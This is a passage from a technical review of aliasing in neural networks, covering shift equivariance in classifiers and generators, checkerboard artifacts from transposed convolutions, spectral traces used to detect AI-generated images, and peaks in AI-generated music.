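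Zhang's remedy is to blur between the two steps. With the kernel ¼, ½, ¼, the result is 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 after it. The two results still differ, but by less, and both now have a mean of 0.75 because the kernel completely removes the alternating wave. The same remedy works for a strided convolution if one runs it with a stride of 1, applies ReLU, then blurs and subsamples.

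Average pooling already includes a blur, with the kernel ½, ½. It turns the original signal into 0, 1, 0, 1 and the shifted one into four values of ½. Both outputs have the same mean, but the shift removes the alternating pattern.

### Blurring in trained classifiers

The effect on real classifiers can be large. According to a later summary of *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018), shifting an image by one pixel could change a network's output with 30% probability. Azulay and Weiss attributed this sensitivity partly to architectures that ignore the sampling theorem.

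Zhang found where a VGG classifier trained on CIFAR-10's 32×32 images loses shift equivariance. Shifts and convolutions wrapped around the image, so edges had no effect. Every layer through the first max operation, computed at stride 1, was perfectly equivariant. After the first subsampling, equivariance held only for shifts by an even number of pixels. Each of the next four subsampling steps doubled that period, until it reached 32 pixels, the width of the image. At that point the architecture no longer guarantees equivariance for smaller shifts.

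Zhang measured consistency on ImageNet, how often a network assigns the same class to two shifted views of the same image. The next table gives the results for ResNet50 with blur kernels of increasing width. It lists the kernel weights before they are scaled to sum to 1.

| Blur kernel | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.16% | 89.20% |
| 1, 1 | 76.81% | 89.96% |
| 1, 2, 1 | 76.83% | 90.91% |
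| 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 77.04% | 91.31% |

Without blurring, ResNet101 reached a consistency of only 89.81%, despite having about twice as many layers as ResNet50. In eight other classifiers, each of the three kernels raised both accuracy and consistency. On the CIFAR-10 network, the dense maximum and a seven-value kernel together added only 12.3% to the running time.

The higher accuracy is surprising, since blurring removes information. Zhang suggests that the blurring acts as a regularizer, but leaves a fuller explanation to later work. The blurred networks also learned smoother convolution kernels, and their predictions were more stable under changes other than shifts, including noise, rotation and scaling.

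### Why blurring is only approximate

The blurred outputs in the example had the same mean, so a classifier that averaged them over all positions would give the same result for both. But if the next layer subtracts 0.75 and applies ReLU, the first output becomes 0, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and the second becomes all zeros, so the means differ again.

*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) points out that downsampling still breaks shift invariance even after ideal low-pass filtering. The downsampled outputs for an input and its shifted copy sample the same smooth curve at different points, so ReLU clips them differently. Without nonlinearities, ideal filtering and a final average would make the network completely shift invariant.

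*Frequency Pooling* (Zhendong Zhang, 2021) computes the Fourier transform of a feature map, deletes every frequency that the smaller grid cannot represent, and transforms back. One such layer is exactly shift-equivariant if we compare its outputs after interpolating them back to full resolution. The interpolation is necessary because a one-pixel shift of the input is a half-pixel shift of the output. Several such layers in a row may not be equivariant, because a function such as ReLU between them is equivariant to whole-pixel shifts of the smaller map but not to half-pixel ones.

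Chaman and Dokmanić instead let the input determine the sampling grid. With a stride of 2, a signal has two interleaved subsamples, one from the even positions and one from the odd. Shifting the input by one step swaps them and may also shift one of them. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, keeps the subsample with the larger sum of squares. In the example, the subsamples of the dense maximum are 0, 1, 0, 1, with a sum of 2, and 1, 1, 1, 1, with a sum of 4. The method therefore returns 1, 1, 1, 1 wherever the signal starts. An image has four subsamples, and the method keeps the same one for all channels.

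Because the outputs are now identical up to a shift, they remain so after ReLU. On CIFAR-10, the method gave ResNet-18 a consistency of 100%, even before training.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Consistency, cyclic shifts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary subsampling | 90.88% | 91.96% |
| Five-value blur | 98.19% | 94.28% |
| Adaptive sampling | 100% | 93.97% |
| Both | 100% | 94.48% |

An exactly invariant output can still be aliased. In the example, the output 1, 1, 1, 1 is stable but has lost the pattern and has the wrong mean. That may be why adding a blur still improved accuracy.

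The guarantee requires one subsample to be strictly larger, though with a five-value blur, ties affected only 10 of 50,000 ImageNet images. A more serious limit is that it assumes images wrap around. With zero padding and ordinary cropping, adaptive sampling alone reached 95.12% on CIFAR-10, about the same as the five-value blur at 95.13%, and the two together reached 96.25%. The guarantee also covers only whole-pixel shifts, which explains why adaptive sampling did so much worse on half-pixel shifts in the vision transformers of Michaeli and Soudry.

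### Learning to live with aliasing

Ordinary classifiers are accurate despite this, so perhaps they learn to compensate. *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2021) tested this by having networks sort 32×32 images of waves into 400 frequencies. ResNets that downsampled twice did better than fully connected networks that did not downsample. Adding channels helped when the images were noisy, but adding depth did not.

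This is likely because different channels can keep different samples of a signal, such as the even samples in one and the odd samples in another. Each channel is aliased, but together they contain all the samples.

The networks did not learn to prevent aliasing. In a ResNet34 trained on ImageNet, roughly half of the frequency components were aliased immediately after downsampling, and most of these mixed several original frequencies. The proportion was almost the same for correctly and incorrectly classified images.

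This is good evidence that aliasing does little harm to accuracy on familiar images, but the experiment did not test shifts. When an image moves by one pixel, the even and odd samples change places, and the later layers have to treat both arrangements alike. Training on randomly shifted images largely teaches them to do this, and it raised the consistency of Zhang's CIFAR-10 network from 88.1% to 96.6%. With a seven-value blur, the network reached 98.1% without shifted images and 98.8% with them.

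Networks do not seem to learn the blur through training alone. When Zhang trained a five-value kernel that started as a good low-pass filter, consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3% while accuracy held steady. The training objective rewards correct labels, so it does little to preserve a filter that mainly improves consistency.

Learned shift invariance may also fail to transfer to unfamiliar images. Azulay and Weiss concluded that data augmentation makes networks invariant to shifts only for images very similar to those in the training set. Chaman and Dokmanić found the same limitation when they turned the CIFAR-10 test images upside down.

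| ResNet-18 | Consistency, upright | Consistency, upside down |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on shifted images | 97.84% | 84.94% |
| Five-value blur | 98.19% | 89.21% |
| Adaptive sampling | 100% | 100% |

The drop for the blurred network suggests that its consistency was also partly learned. Only the network with adaptive sampling stayed consistent, though its accuracy, like the others', fell below 50%.

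### Which regions a network can relate

Pooling involves another assumption, which filtering leaves untouched. The shape of the windows determines which parts of an image come together early in the network and which only near the end. Cohen and Shashua (2016), in *Inductive Bias of Deep Convolutional Networks through Pooling Geometry*, made this precise with a measure called separation rank. Divide the input into two parts, A and B. The separation rank of a function h is the smallest number R for which

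h(A, B) = g₁(A) g′₁(B) + … + g_R(A) g′_R(B).

A function of rank 1 is a product of one factor for each part, so it cannot measure whether the two parts match. The function (x − y)², which compares its inputs, has rank 3 because it expands to x² − 2xy + y². A higher rank allows a more complicated relation between the parts.

The proofs concern networks that pool by multiplying the values in each window. Suppose such a network uses 2×2 windows on a 32×32 image. If A and B are the black and white squares of a checkerboard, the division splits all 256 windows of the first pooling layer, and the rank can be at least 2²⁵⁶. If A and B are the top and bottom halves of the image, the division splits none of the windows, and the rank cannot exceed the number of channels in the last hidden layer, which was at most 128 in the experiments. So the network can relate neighboring pixels in very complicated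 ways but large separate regions only in fairly simple ones. This suits most photographs, where nearby pixels are the most strongly related.

Pooling windows of different shapes suit different tasks. Cohen and Shashua compared square windows with "mirror" windows, which group each pixel with its reflections across the vertical and horizontal midlines, on images of random blobs with holes. Networks with square windows were clearly better at telling whether a blob was nearly solid, which depends on neighboring pixels, while networks with mirror windows were clearly better at telling whether it was symmetric from left to right, which depends on distant pixels.

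Networks with ReLU and either max or average pooling behaved the same way. The proofs do not cover these networks, so the evidence for ordinary networks is experimental, and it comes from artificial images designed to separate the two cases. Still, it shows that a pooling layer can be wrong for a task even when shifts don't matter.

### Textures that stick to the screen

Aliasing is easier to see in networks that produce images. Zhang tested one that turns a labeled plan of a building's facade into a realistic picture. As Zhang shifted the plan sideways, one window changed from two vertical bars to a single bar and back. Moderate blurring in the downsampling and upsampling layers kept the window the same, but the strongest blurring also smoothed away detail.

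Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021), in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, studied a related fault in StyleGAN2, an image generator trained against a second network, the discriminator, that tries to tell generated pictures from real ones. When a generated head turns, hair and skin texture tend to stay at the same pixels, as if stuck to the screen. To show this, they averaged many slight variations of one animal picture. If the fur's details had moved with the animal, the average would have been blurred, but much of the fur stayed sharp.

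To produce textures with fixed positions, a generator needs information about absolute position. Some comes from the image borders and from the random noise that StyleGAN2 adds at each pixel. More comes from aliasing, because upsampling leaves faint traces of the pixel grid and functions such as ReLU create frequencies that the grid cannot represent. For example, ReLU turns a wave with three cycles over eight samples into a mixture that includes a wave with six cycles, which looks exactly like a wave with two cycles when sampled at those eight points. Karras and colleagues found that training amplifies even very weak aliasing and combines it across resolutions into these textures.

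The repair treats each map as a continuous signal represented by its pixels. The network doubles the resolution before each nonlinearity to make room for new frequencies, then filters out those that are too high and returns to the original resolution. The table shows results on 256×256 face images as the main changes are added cumulatively from top to bottom. FID measures the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. Equivariance measures how closely a shifted output matches the output from a shifted input, so higher is better.

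| Generator | FID | Equivariance to shifts (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 with waves as its input | 4.79 | 16.23 |
| No pixel noise, simpler design | 5.21 | 19.47 |
| Margins around the maps, better upsampling filters | 6.02 | 24.62 |
| Filtered nonlinearities | 6.35 | 30.60 |
| Lower cutoff frequencies | 4.78 | 43.90 |
| Learned shift and rotation of the input | 4.64 | 45.20 |
| Separate filter settings for each layer (StyleGAN3-T) | 4.62 | 63.01 |

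The mean squared difference falls by a factor of about 48,000 from the first row to the last. Image quality got worse at first, probably because the filters restricted what the feature maps could contain, but lowering the cutoffs reversed the decline. A practical filter cuts off gradually, so a cutoff set exactly at the highest frequency the grid can represent lets some higher frequencies through. In one example, lowering the cutoff improved the worst-case suppression from 6 to 40 decibels, leaving a hundredth of the unwanted wave's amplitude instead of half.

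At 1024×1024 pixels, StyleGAN3-T took 42% more GPU time to train than StyleGAN2, and a version that is also equivariant to rotation took 103% more. On faces at varying positions, StyleGAN3-T had a slightly better FID than StyleGAN2 (3.67 against 3.79). On faces aligned to the same position, it was slightly worse (2.79 against 2.70), perhaps because absolute position is useful when the eyes are always in the same place.

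The repair removed most of the sticking, but teeth still failed to move properly with the head. Karras and colleagues suspect the cause is the discriminator, which they had not changed and which may score images higher when the front teeth are at certain pixels. Assuming smooth shifts also works poorly for retro pixel graphics and badly downsampled cartoons, whose jagged edges have to stay aligned with the pixel grid.

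StyleGAN3 images also contain other artifacts. *Efficient Image Generation with Variadic Attention Heads* (2022) describes bands across the skin in nearly every picture of a curated StyleGAN3 set, and almost hexagonal patterns in one subject's glasses. StyleGAN2 samples did not show the same banding. These observations are a reason not to assume that "alias-free" means free of artifacts, though they come from visual inspection and do not identify the cause.

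### Latent diffusion

Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion are harder to repair because they chain several networks. An encoder shrinks the image by a factor of eight in each direction, the U-Net works on the resulting latent, and a decoder enlarges the U-Net's output. Shifting the latent by an eighth of a pixel should therefore shift the final image by one pixel. In Stable Diffusion, however, textures often stay in place for several such steps and then jump.

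*Alias-Free Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) applies methods from StyleGAN3 to this chain and finds that they are not enough, because aliasing grows during training. The remedy is to add a penalty to the training objective,

‖f(Sx) − S′f(x)‖²,

where S shifts the input and S′ shifts the output by the corresponding distance. The table shows what each part contributes to the encoder and decoder. The FID here compares reconstructed pictures with real ones.

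| Encoder and decoder | Decoder equivariance (dB) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Standard modules | 21.36 | 0.63 |
| Anti-aliased modules, random weights | 29.02 | – |
| Anti-aliased modules, trained | 24.61 | 0.86 |
| Anti-aliased modules, trained with the penalty | 33.88 | 1.00 |
| Standard modules, trained with the penalty | 30.74 | 4.18 |

The anti-aliased modules are meant to build in equivariance, but they are imperfect at borders and nonlinearities, and the network probably learns to exploit the remaining errors. The penalty is a soft bias against this. It degrades the images much more when the network lacks suitable modules.

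The U-Net's attention layers need a separate change. They combine information from all positions, so their output changes when a shift moves part of the picture out of the frame. Making every shifted version attend to the same unshifted reference picture solves this.

For generated faces, the full method raised equivariance to 28.06 decibels, from 21.69 for a standard model that used the reference picture only when generating, but it worsened FID from 14.91 to 19.05. The trained model was also slightly less equivariant than an untrained copy with random weights, which scored 29.68. The trade-off may still be worthwhile for video, where flicker is conspicuous. When the input was warped to follow the motion between two video frames, standard Stable Diffusion's output matched the correspondingly warped picture to 21.95 decibels, and the alias-free version's output matched to 26.10.

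## Transposed convolution: where checkerboard patterns come from

Networks that generate images or label every pixel have to enlarge their feature maps, which requires new values between the old ones. A transposed convolution computes these values with learned weights, and with most sets of weights its output has a grid pattern even when the input is uniform.

### Two equivalent descriptions

An ordinary convolution with kernel (a, b, c), stride 2 and no padding turns seven samples into three, so its matrix has three rows and seven columns. Swapping the rows and columns gives the matrix of the transposed convolution, which turns three samples into seven.

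| | x(0) | x(1) | x(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| y(0) | a | 0 | 0 |
| y(1) | b | 0 | 0 |
| y(2) | c | a | 0 |
| y(3) | 0 | b | 0 |
| y(4) | 0 | c | a |
| y(5) | 0 | 0 | b |
| y(6) | 0 | 0 | c |

Each column of the matrix holds a copy of the kernel, starting two rows below the copy in the previous column. With a kernel of size k and a stride of s, i inputs produce s(i − 1) + k outputs. As *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* points out, transposed convolution restores the size of the original signal but not its values. Backpropagation through a strided convolution multiplies by the same matrix, so gradients can show the same patterns.

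A transposed convolution with stride s can also be described as inserting s − 1 zeros between neighboring inputs, then applying an ordinary convolution with a stride of 1. With s = 2, the input becomes x(0), 0, x(1), 0, x(2), and sliding the kernel over it, with more zeros beyond the ends, gives the same seven outputs. In practice, software skips the multiplications by zero. The convolution treats every position alike, so only the inserted zeros can make even and odd positions differ and produce a grid.

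### Counting overlaps

Away from the ends, the rows of the matrix alternate between one weight and two. If all weights and inputs are 1, the output is 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1. In *Upsampling artifacts in neural audio synthesis*, Pons, Pascual and colleagues (2020) used a constant input like this one to show that the module itself adds a rapid oscillation. In an image, the number of weights contributing to each pixel is the row count times the column count.

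| Contributions per pixel | Even column | Odd column |
|---|---|---|
| Even row | 4 | 2 |
| Odd row | 2 | 1 |

Some pixels therefore receive four times as many contributions as their diagonal neighbors. Generators usually stack several such layers. Odena and colleagues note that the layers could cancel each other's patterns but often compound them, which produces artifacts at several scales.

A kernel of size 4 with a stride of 2 avoids this unevenness because it contributes exactly twice to every output sample except those near the ends.

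### When a constant stays constant

Counting overlaps ignores the values of the weights. For a constant input v, the kernel a, b, c gives (a + c)v at the even positions and bv at the odd ones. The output is flat only if

b = a + c.

The kernel ½, 1, ½ satisfies this despite its uneven overlap, while 1, 1, 1 does not. For a kernel a, b, c, d with a stride of 2, the condition is

a + c = b + d.

With a stride of 2, copies of the kernel 1, 2, 3, 4 overlap evenly but turn a constant input of 1 into an output that alternates between 4 and 6. If the kernel size equals the stride, the copies don't overlap, but a constant input produces repeated copies of the kernel, so the output is uniform only if all the kernel's weights are equal.

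Sugawara, Shiota and Kiya (2018), in *Super-Resolution using Convolutional Neural Networks without Any Checkerboard Artifacts*, take the general condition from older work on signal processing. Taking every s-th weight, starting from each of the first s in turn, divides the kernel into s groups. A constant input gives a flat output if and only if all the groups have the same sum. In one dimension, this means the kernel is a block of s ones convolved with some other kernel. For instance, when s = 2, convolving 1, 1 with a, c gives a, a + c, c.

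For a 3×3 kernel and a stride of 2, the center weight must equal the sum of the four corners, the sum of the weights to its left and right, and the sum of those above and below. The learned weights have to satisfy these equations for every pair of input and output channels. The grids from different channels could also cancel, but only if the channels' values are in the right proportions. Odena and colleagues call this a tricky balance and add that avoiding the artifact sacrifices some of the model's capacity.

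The same algebra explains why the grid is worst in strong colors. With a kernel of size 3, neighboring outputs differ by (a + c − b)v, which grows in proportion to the input v. The layer's bias term adds the same amount everywhere, so it creates no grid. The network can produce an average color mostly from the bias, but a bright red requires a large v, which makes the grid stronger.

With random weights, even overlap does not prevent the checkerboard pattern. If the weights are independent with mean zero and variance σ², the difference between neighboring outputs has variance 3σ² for uneven overlap (a + c − b) and 4σ² for even overlap (a + c − b − d). A kernel size that gives even overlap prevents the pattern only if the weights also satisfy a + c = b + d.

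### The same condition in frequencies

Inserting zeros has a simple effect on the spectrum. Let x′ be the signal of length 2N that results from putting a zero after each of the N samples of x. Only the even positions contribute to its transform, so

X′(k) = (1/2N) Σ x(n) e^(−2πik·2n/2N) = ½ · (1/N) Σ x(n) e^(−2πikn/N).

For k below N, this is half the original X(k). The exponential does not change when k increases by N, so the upper half of the new spectrum is a copy of the lower half. *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Karaman and Chang, 2019) used this derivation to explain the traces that upsampling leaves in images.

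Inserting zeros also copies the constant component. The signal 2, 2, 2, 2 becomes 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, which is a constant 1 plus an alternating wave of amplitude 1. The kernel must remove this wave, so its response at half a cycle per sample must be zero. That response is a − b + c for a kernel of size 3 and a − b + c − d for size 4. Setting each to zero gives the two flatness conditions again.

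Feature maps tend to have a large constant component because ReLU never outputs negative values and bias terms add offsets. Pons and colleagues found much weaker tones in an untrained audio network after removing the bias terms and the first layer's ReLUs.

### Resize-convolution

Odena and colleagues tested a replacement called resize-convolution, which enlarges the map with a fixed rule and then applies an ordinary convolution. Nearest-neighbor interpolation, for example, enlarges the map by repeating each value, so a constant map stays constant. The convolution then cannot introduce a grid because it applies the same weights everywhere.

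This module is a transposed convolution with a restricted kernel. If the ordinary convolution has the weights p, q, r, doubling each value and then convolving is the same as a transposed convolution with the kernel

p, p + q, q + r, r.

The first and third weights sum to p + q + r, and so do the second and fourth. Resize-convolution therefore makes the flatness condition a hard bias that training cannot undo.

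Odena and colleagues compared three versions of an image generator that they trained against a discriminator.

| Layers with transposed convolution | Pattern in the images |
|---|---|
| Last two | repeats every 2 and every 4 pixels |
| Last one only | repeats every 2 pixels |
| None | no visible pattern |

The spacing matches the derivation. The second-to-last layer produces a pattern that repeats every two pixels of its output, and the last layer doubles that distance to four. If the training images caused the pattern, changing a single layer would probably not add or remove a particular spacing.

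Both versions with transposed convolution showed the artifacts even before training. A discriminator with a strided first layer can also cause a grid pattern through its gradients.

A further test used style transfer, in which a network trained non-adversarially repaints a photograph in the style of an artwork. The network produced heavy checkerboards with transposed convolutions but none with resize-convolutions.

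The evidence for this is sample images, not measurements. Marnerides, Bashford-Rogers and Debattista (2020), in *Spectrally Consistent UNet for High Fidelity Image Transformations*, later measured the spectra of untrained U-Nets, averaging over 50 sets of random weights and 50 input images. They used 4×4 kernels with a stride of 2 to rule out uneven overlap. The transposed convolutions still produced regular peaks, including one at a period of two pixels. This agrees with the variance calculation above and shows that the peaks do not depend on a particular draw of weights.

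### What resizing leaves behind and what it costs

Flatness removes only the copy of the constant component. Other frequencies also leave copies, which simple interpolation weakens but doesn't remove. The table shows the amplitudes of a wave and its copy after interpolation doubles the number of samples, starting from a wave of amplitude 1. Ideal interpolation would give 1 for the wave and 0 for its copy in every row.

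| Cycles per input sample | Nearest neighbor: wave | Nearest neighbor: copy | Linear: wave | Linear: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 1/4 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 3/8 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

Linear interpolation suppresses the copies better but also weakens more of the fine detail that may be useful to the network. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that nearest-neighbor upsampling reduces the traces in generated images but does not eliminate them. They add that a filter strong enough to eliminate the traces might make the images too blurry.

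It is less clear which interpolation method works best. Odena and colleagues got their best results with nearest neighbor and struggled to make bilinear interpolation, the two-dimensional version of linear interpolation, work. They suggest that their other settings may have happened to suit nearest neighbor, or that bilinear interpolation resists fine features too strongly. In the untrained U-Nets of Marnerides and colleagues, however, nearest neighbor severely suppressed particular frequencies, and bilinear interpolation gave a less distorted spectrum. A less distorted spectrum before training evidently does not guarantee good results after training.

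In *Improving Feature Stability during Upsampling*, Agnihotri, Grabinski and Keuper (2023) observe that when networks that label every pixel use bilinear upsampling, the labeled regions often have overly smooth edges and miss thin details. Interpolation also scored lower in audio. When Pons and colleagues trained similar networks to separate songs into their parts, the signal-to-distortion ratio was 5.35 decibels with transposed convolution, 5.17 with nearest neighbor and 4.62 with linear interpolation. In informal listening, however, the transposed convolutions could still produce tones after training, especially in silent passages and on unfamiliar sounds, while the interpolating networks did not have this problem.

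Agnihotri and colleagues propose keeping the learned kernel but enlarging it to at least 7×7. The ideal interpolation filter is a wave that fades with distance but never ends, so a small kernel can only approximate it crudely. Very large kernels are harder to train and tend to lose local detail, so their 11×11 version runs a 3×3 kernel in parallel. Marnerides and colleagues instead use the sharper feature maps from the first half of the U-Net to guide the upsampling. In their untrained networks, this preserved most of the input's spectrum.

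### Sub-pixel convolution

Resize-convolution is also slow, because the convolution runs on the enlarged map. According to *The Devil is in the Decoder* (2017), bilinear upsampling followed by a convolution takes four times as much computation as a transposed convolution. Sub-pixel convolution, from *Real-Time Single Image and Video Super-Resolution* (2016), does all its calculations at low resolution instead. To enlarge an image by a factor of r in each direction, it computes r² small maps and interleaves their pixels.

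Shi, Caballero and colleagues (2016), in *Is the deconvolution layer the same as a convolutional layer?*, show that this is a transposed convolution in another form. In one dimension, the kernel (1, 2, 3, 4) with a stride of 2 splits into the filters (1, 3) and (2, 4), one for the even-numbered outputs and the other for the odd. The overlap is uniform by construction, but for a constant input the output is flat only if the two filters have the same sum. Sugawara and colleagues point out that each interleaved map also has its own bias term, and unequal biases produce a grid even when the filters match.

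Aitken, Ledig and colleagues (2017), in *Checkerboard artifact free sub-pixel convolution*, attribute the grid in untrained sub-pixel layers to the independent random filters that compute neighboring pixels. To remove it, they draw one filter at random and copy it to all r² positions. If the bias terms are also equal, the layer initially acts as an ordinary convolution followed by nearest-neighbor enlargement, so it produces no grid. Training can later make the filters differ, so this is a soft inductive bias.

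To test the method, they trained networks to double the resolution of photographs, using 350,000 ImageNet images and eight million updates. With the same amount of computation, sub-pixel convolution had a substantially lower test error than resize-convolution, probably because its last layer had 19,200 weights rather than 4,800. The special initialization lowered the error further.

The kernels of the three networks looked more alike by the end of training. The networks can apparently learn smooth kernels when the objective compares each output pixel with a known correct one, because any grid then counts directly as an error. That is an easier case than image generation, which has no single correct output. Aitken and colleagues did not test objectives that run the image through another network, and they do not solve the artifacts that those objectives produce.

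### Fixed smoothing layers

Sugawara and colleagues guarantee flatness by adding a fixed filter after the upsampling layer. The filter sums the values in a window of s × s pixels. A pattern that repeats every s pixels has the same sum in every such window, so the filter turns it into a constant. The filter also removes a grid caused by unequal biases.

They tested it on networks that enlarge images by a factor of four in each direction. Without the filter, both transposed and sub-pixel convolution produced checkerboards, which were milder when the training loss was computed on pixels than on a classifier's feature maps. Adding the filter to a trained network removed the grid, but training with the filter in place gave better images. For transposed convolution, the filter can also be built into the kernel, which saves time. The next table gives their running times for a 128×128 input.

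| Upsampling method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Transposed convolution | 0.024 |
| With the filter inside the kernel | 0.030 |
| With the filter afterward | 0.035 |
| Sub-pixel convolution | 0.044 |
| With the filter afterward | 0.062 |
| Resize-convolution | 0.299 |

Only plain transposed and plain sub-pixel convolution produced checkerboards, so resize-convolution uses more computation than necessary to get a flat output. Much of the extra computation probably comes from enlarging the input fourfold in each dimension, which makes the convolution run on 16 times as many pixels.

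Kinoshita and Kiya (2020), in *Fixed Smooth Convolutional Layer for Avoiding Checkerboard Artifacts in CNNs*, apply the block filter repeatedly to get a smoother one. For a stride of 2, the kernel 1, 1 becomes 1, 2, 1 and then 1, 3, 3, 1. In a generator of 64×64 faces, each of these filters suppressed the checkerboard. The sample faces looked sharper with the smoother filters, which is surprising because smoother filters remove more detail. The paper gives no numerical score for this comparison.

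Kinoshita and Kiya also put the block filter before the strided convolutions of image classifiers. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 81.2% to 86.2% for ResNet-18 and from 85.2% to 86.3% for ResNet-101. They attribute the gain to the removal of checkerboards from the gradients. But the filter also blurs the feature map before subsampling, which reduces aliasing and is known to improve accuracy, so we can't tell from this experiment which effect caused the gain.

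### Detecting generated images

An artifact that depends on a generator's modules can help identify its images. Zhang and colleagues studied CycleGAN, a generator that turns one kind of picture into another, such as horses into zebras. The spectrum of one generated face had bright spots at a quarter of a cycle per pixel, horizontally and vertically. These spots correspond to patterns that repeat every four pixels, as expected from two successive doublings of resolution.

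They trained one classifier on pixels and another on spectra, each with real and generated images from a single category, and tested them on 14 categories. A third classifier, also trained on spectra, was trained without any CycleGAN images. Its "fake" images were copies of real photographs, made by a generator with CycleGAN's architecture that had learned to reproduce them.

| Training category | Pixels | Spectra | Spectra of reproduced photographs |
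|---|---|---|---|
| Horses | 81.2% | 92.9% | 94.0% |
| Zebras | 64.4% | 85.2% | 80.2% |
| Summer landscapes | 87.2% | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| Winter landscapes | 85.5% | 92.1% | 72.4% |

The third classifier's success suggests that much of the trace comes from the architecture and not from what CycleGAN learned to draw. But when the training category was apples, the classifier trained on spectra did worse than the one trained on pixels (57.1% against 63.7%). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to heavy compression of the original photographs, which had left few high frequencies.

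*Watch your Up-Convolution* (2020) reported that the common upsampling methods all distort the spectra of generated images. According to Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, this work reduced each spectrum to a single curve to detect generated images. It also proposed a training penalty for spectra that differ from those of real images. In this report's terms, the penalty is a soft inductive bias against the distortion.

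Replacing zero insertion in a generator's last upsampling step also largely eliminates the excess of high frequencies, according to a 2021 finding cited in *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes this small change as enough to defeat frequency-based detectors. The finding is good evidence that zero insertion causes the excess, but it is a problem for detection because anyone who controls the generator can make the change.

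Newer generators also leave much less of this trace, even without any attempt to evade detection. *S^2F-Net* (2026) finds that average spectra of images from diffusion models lack the clusters of high-frequency energy typical of earlier generators, and attributes this to better upsampling and noise modeling. Latent diffusion models still leave a different kind of trace. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) passed real photographs through the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, with no diffusion in between. The resulting errors correlated (0.600) with the changes that the full model makes to the background when it edits only part of a picture. The decoder produces every pixel of the final image, so it leaves a trace even in areas the edit was not meant to change.

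Detectors built for one form of upsampling work less well on newer generators. NPR (2024) uses the differences between pixels within 2×2 blocks. *EviDet* (2026) explains that this limits the detector to artifacts of one shape and scale, so it performs worse when a generator uses another upsampling method or refines the image further after upsampling. Li and colleagues tested detectors on nine collections of images from GANs (generators trained against a discriminator), diffusion models and autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on real and generated images. Guessing gives 50%.

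| Detector | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| NPR (2024) | 45.4% |
| DDA (2025) | 90.0% |
| DDA with a larger image model | 94.2% |
| STAL (2026), by Li and colleagues | 97.0% |

A score of 2.9% on one collection lowers NPR's average. Without that collection, NPR averages 50.8%, still no better than guessing. New generators cannot fully explain the poor results, because NPR scored only 47.9% on a collection made entirely with 13 GANs. Compression, resizing or differences from NPR's training data may matter as much as the choice of upsampling module.

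STAL uses another trace, a slight rise at the highest frequencies, where the spectra of real photographs keep falling. Li and colleagues found it in GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models, including models that do not insert zeros in their last upsampling step. They attribute this to functions such as ReLU, which create new high frequencies that the trained convolutions pass on and strengthen. The rise almost vanished when they removed these functions from Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder, and it was much weaker with random weights. The rise therefore depends heavily on training, unlike the checkerboard of an untrained generator.

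The new trace explains only part of STAL's accuracy. The same detector without any spectral information reached 94.2%, as listed in the table, so the spectrum added 2.8 percentage points. Both versions were trained on real photographs paired with reconstructions of them, much like the third classifier of Zhang and colleagues in 2019.

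## A test of the theory: spectral peaks in AI-generated music

If transposed convolutions copy the constant component of a signal, generated music should contain peaks at predictable frequencies. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues, 2025) calculates these frequencies and then looks for the peaks in real systems.

Many music generators produce a compact sequence, called a latent, which a decoder turns into a waveform, usually with several transposed convolutions. The decoder often comes from a neural audio codec, a network that compresses recordings and restores them. Encodec and DAC are widely used codecs.

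### Counting the peaks

Suppose a layer has a stride of k and its input has f samples per second. Inserting zeros puts copies of the constant component at 0, f, 2f, ..., up to kf/2, the highest frequency the output can represent. That makes ⌊k/2⌋ + 1 peaks, or five for a stride of 8. The next layer copies these peaks along with the rest of the spectrum. After several layers there are ⌊P/2⌋ + 1 peaks, where P is the product of the strides.

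Encodec has strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2, whose product is 320, so it should produce 161 peaks. One version outputs 48,000 samples per second, so its latent has 150 steps per second and the peaks are 150 Hz apart.

| Stage | Samples per second | Highest frequency (Hz) | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | 150 | 75 | 1 |
| After stride 8 | 1,200 | 600 | 5 |
| After stride 5 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 21 |
| After stride 4 | 24,000 | 12,000 | 81 |
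| After stride 2 | 48,000 | 24,000 | 161 |

Each layer can also add a constant through bias terms or ReLU. A constant added after the first layer produces peaks at multiples of 1,200 Hz, and one added after the second produces peaks at multiples of 6,000 Hz. These frequencies are already among the 161, so the number of peaks stays the same, but some may become taller.

Afchar and colleagues suggest that the peaks could identify the stride of every layer in an unknown generator, but the peaks' positions depend only on the product of the strides. Strides of 2, 4, 5 and 8, in that order, would put peaks at the same 161 frequencies. One would have to infer the order from the peaks' heights, which also depend on the learned kernels.

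A constant kernel as long as the stride would remove every peak except the one at 0 Hz. Afchar and colleagues think training is unlikely to remove them all, because a kernel has few weights and its response therefore changes slowly with frequency. The flatness condition from the previous section would require a layer with a stride of 8 to satisfy seven equations for each pair of input and output channels.

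They also argue that the result holds for linear interpolation, which is the same as inserting zeros and applying a triangular filter. This seems wrong for these peaks, since linear interpolation keeps a constant signal constant and leaves copies only of other frequencies.

### What the derivation leaves out

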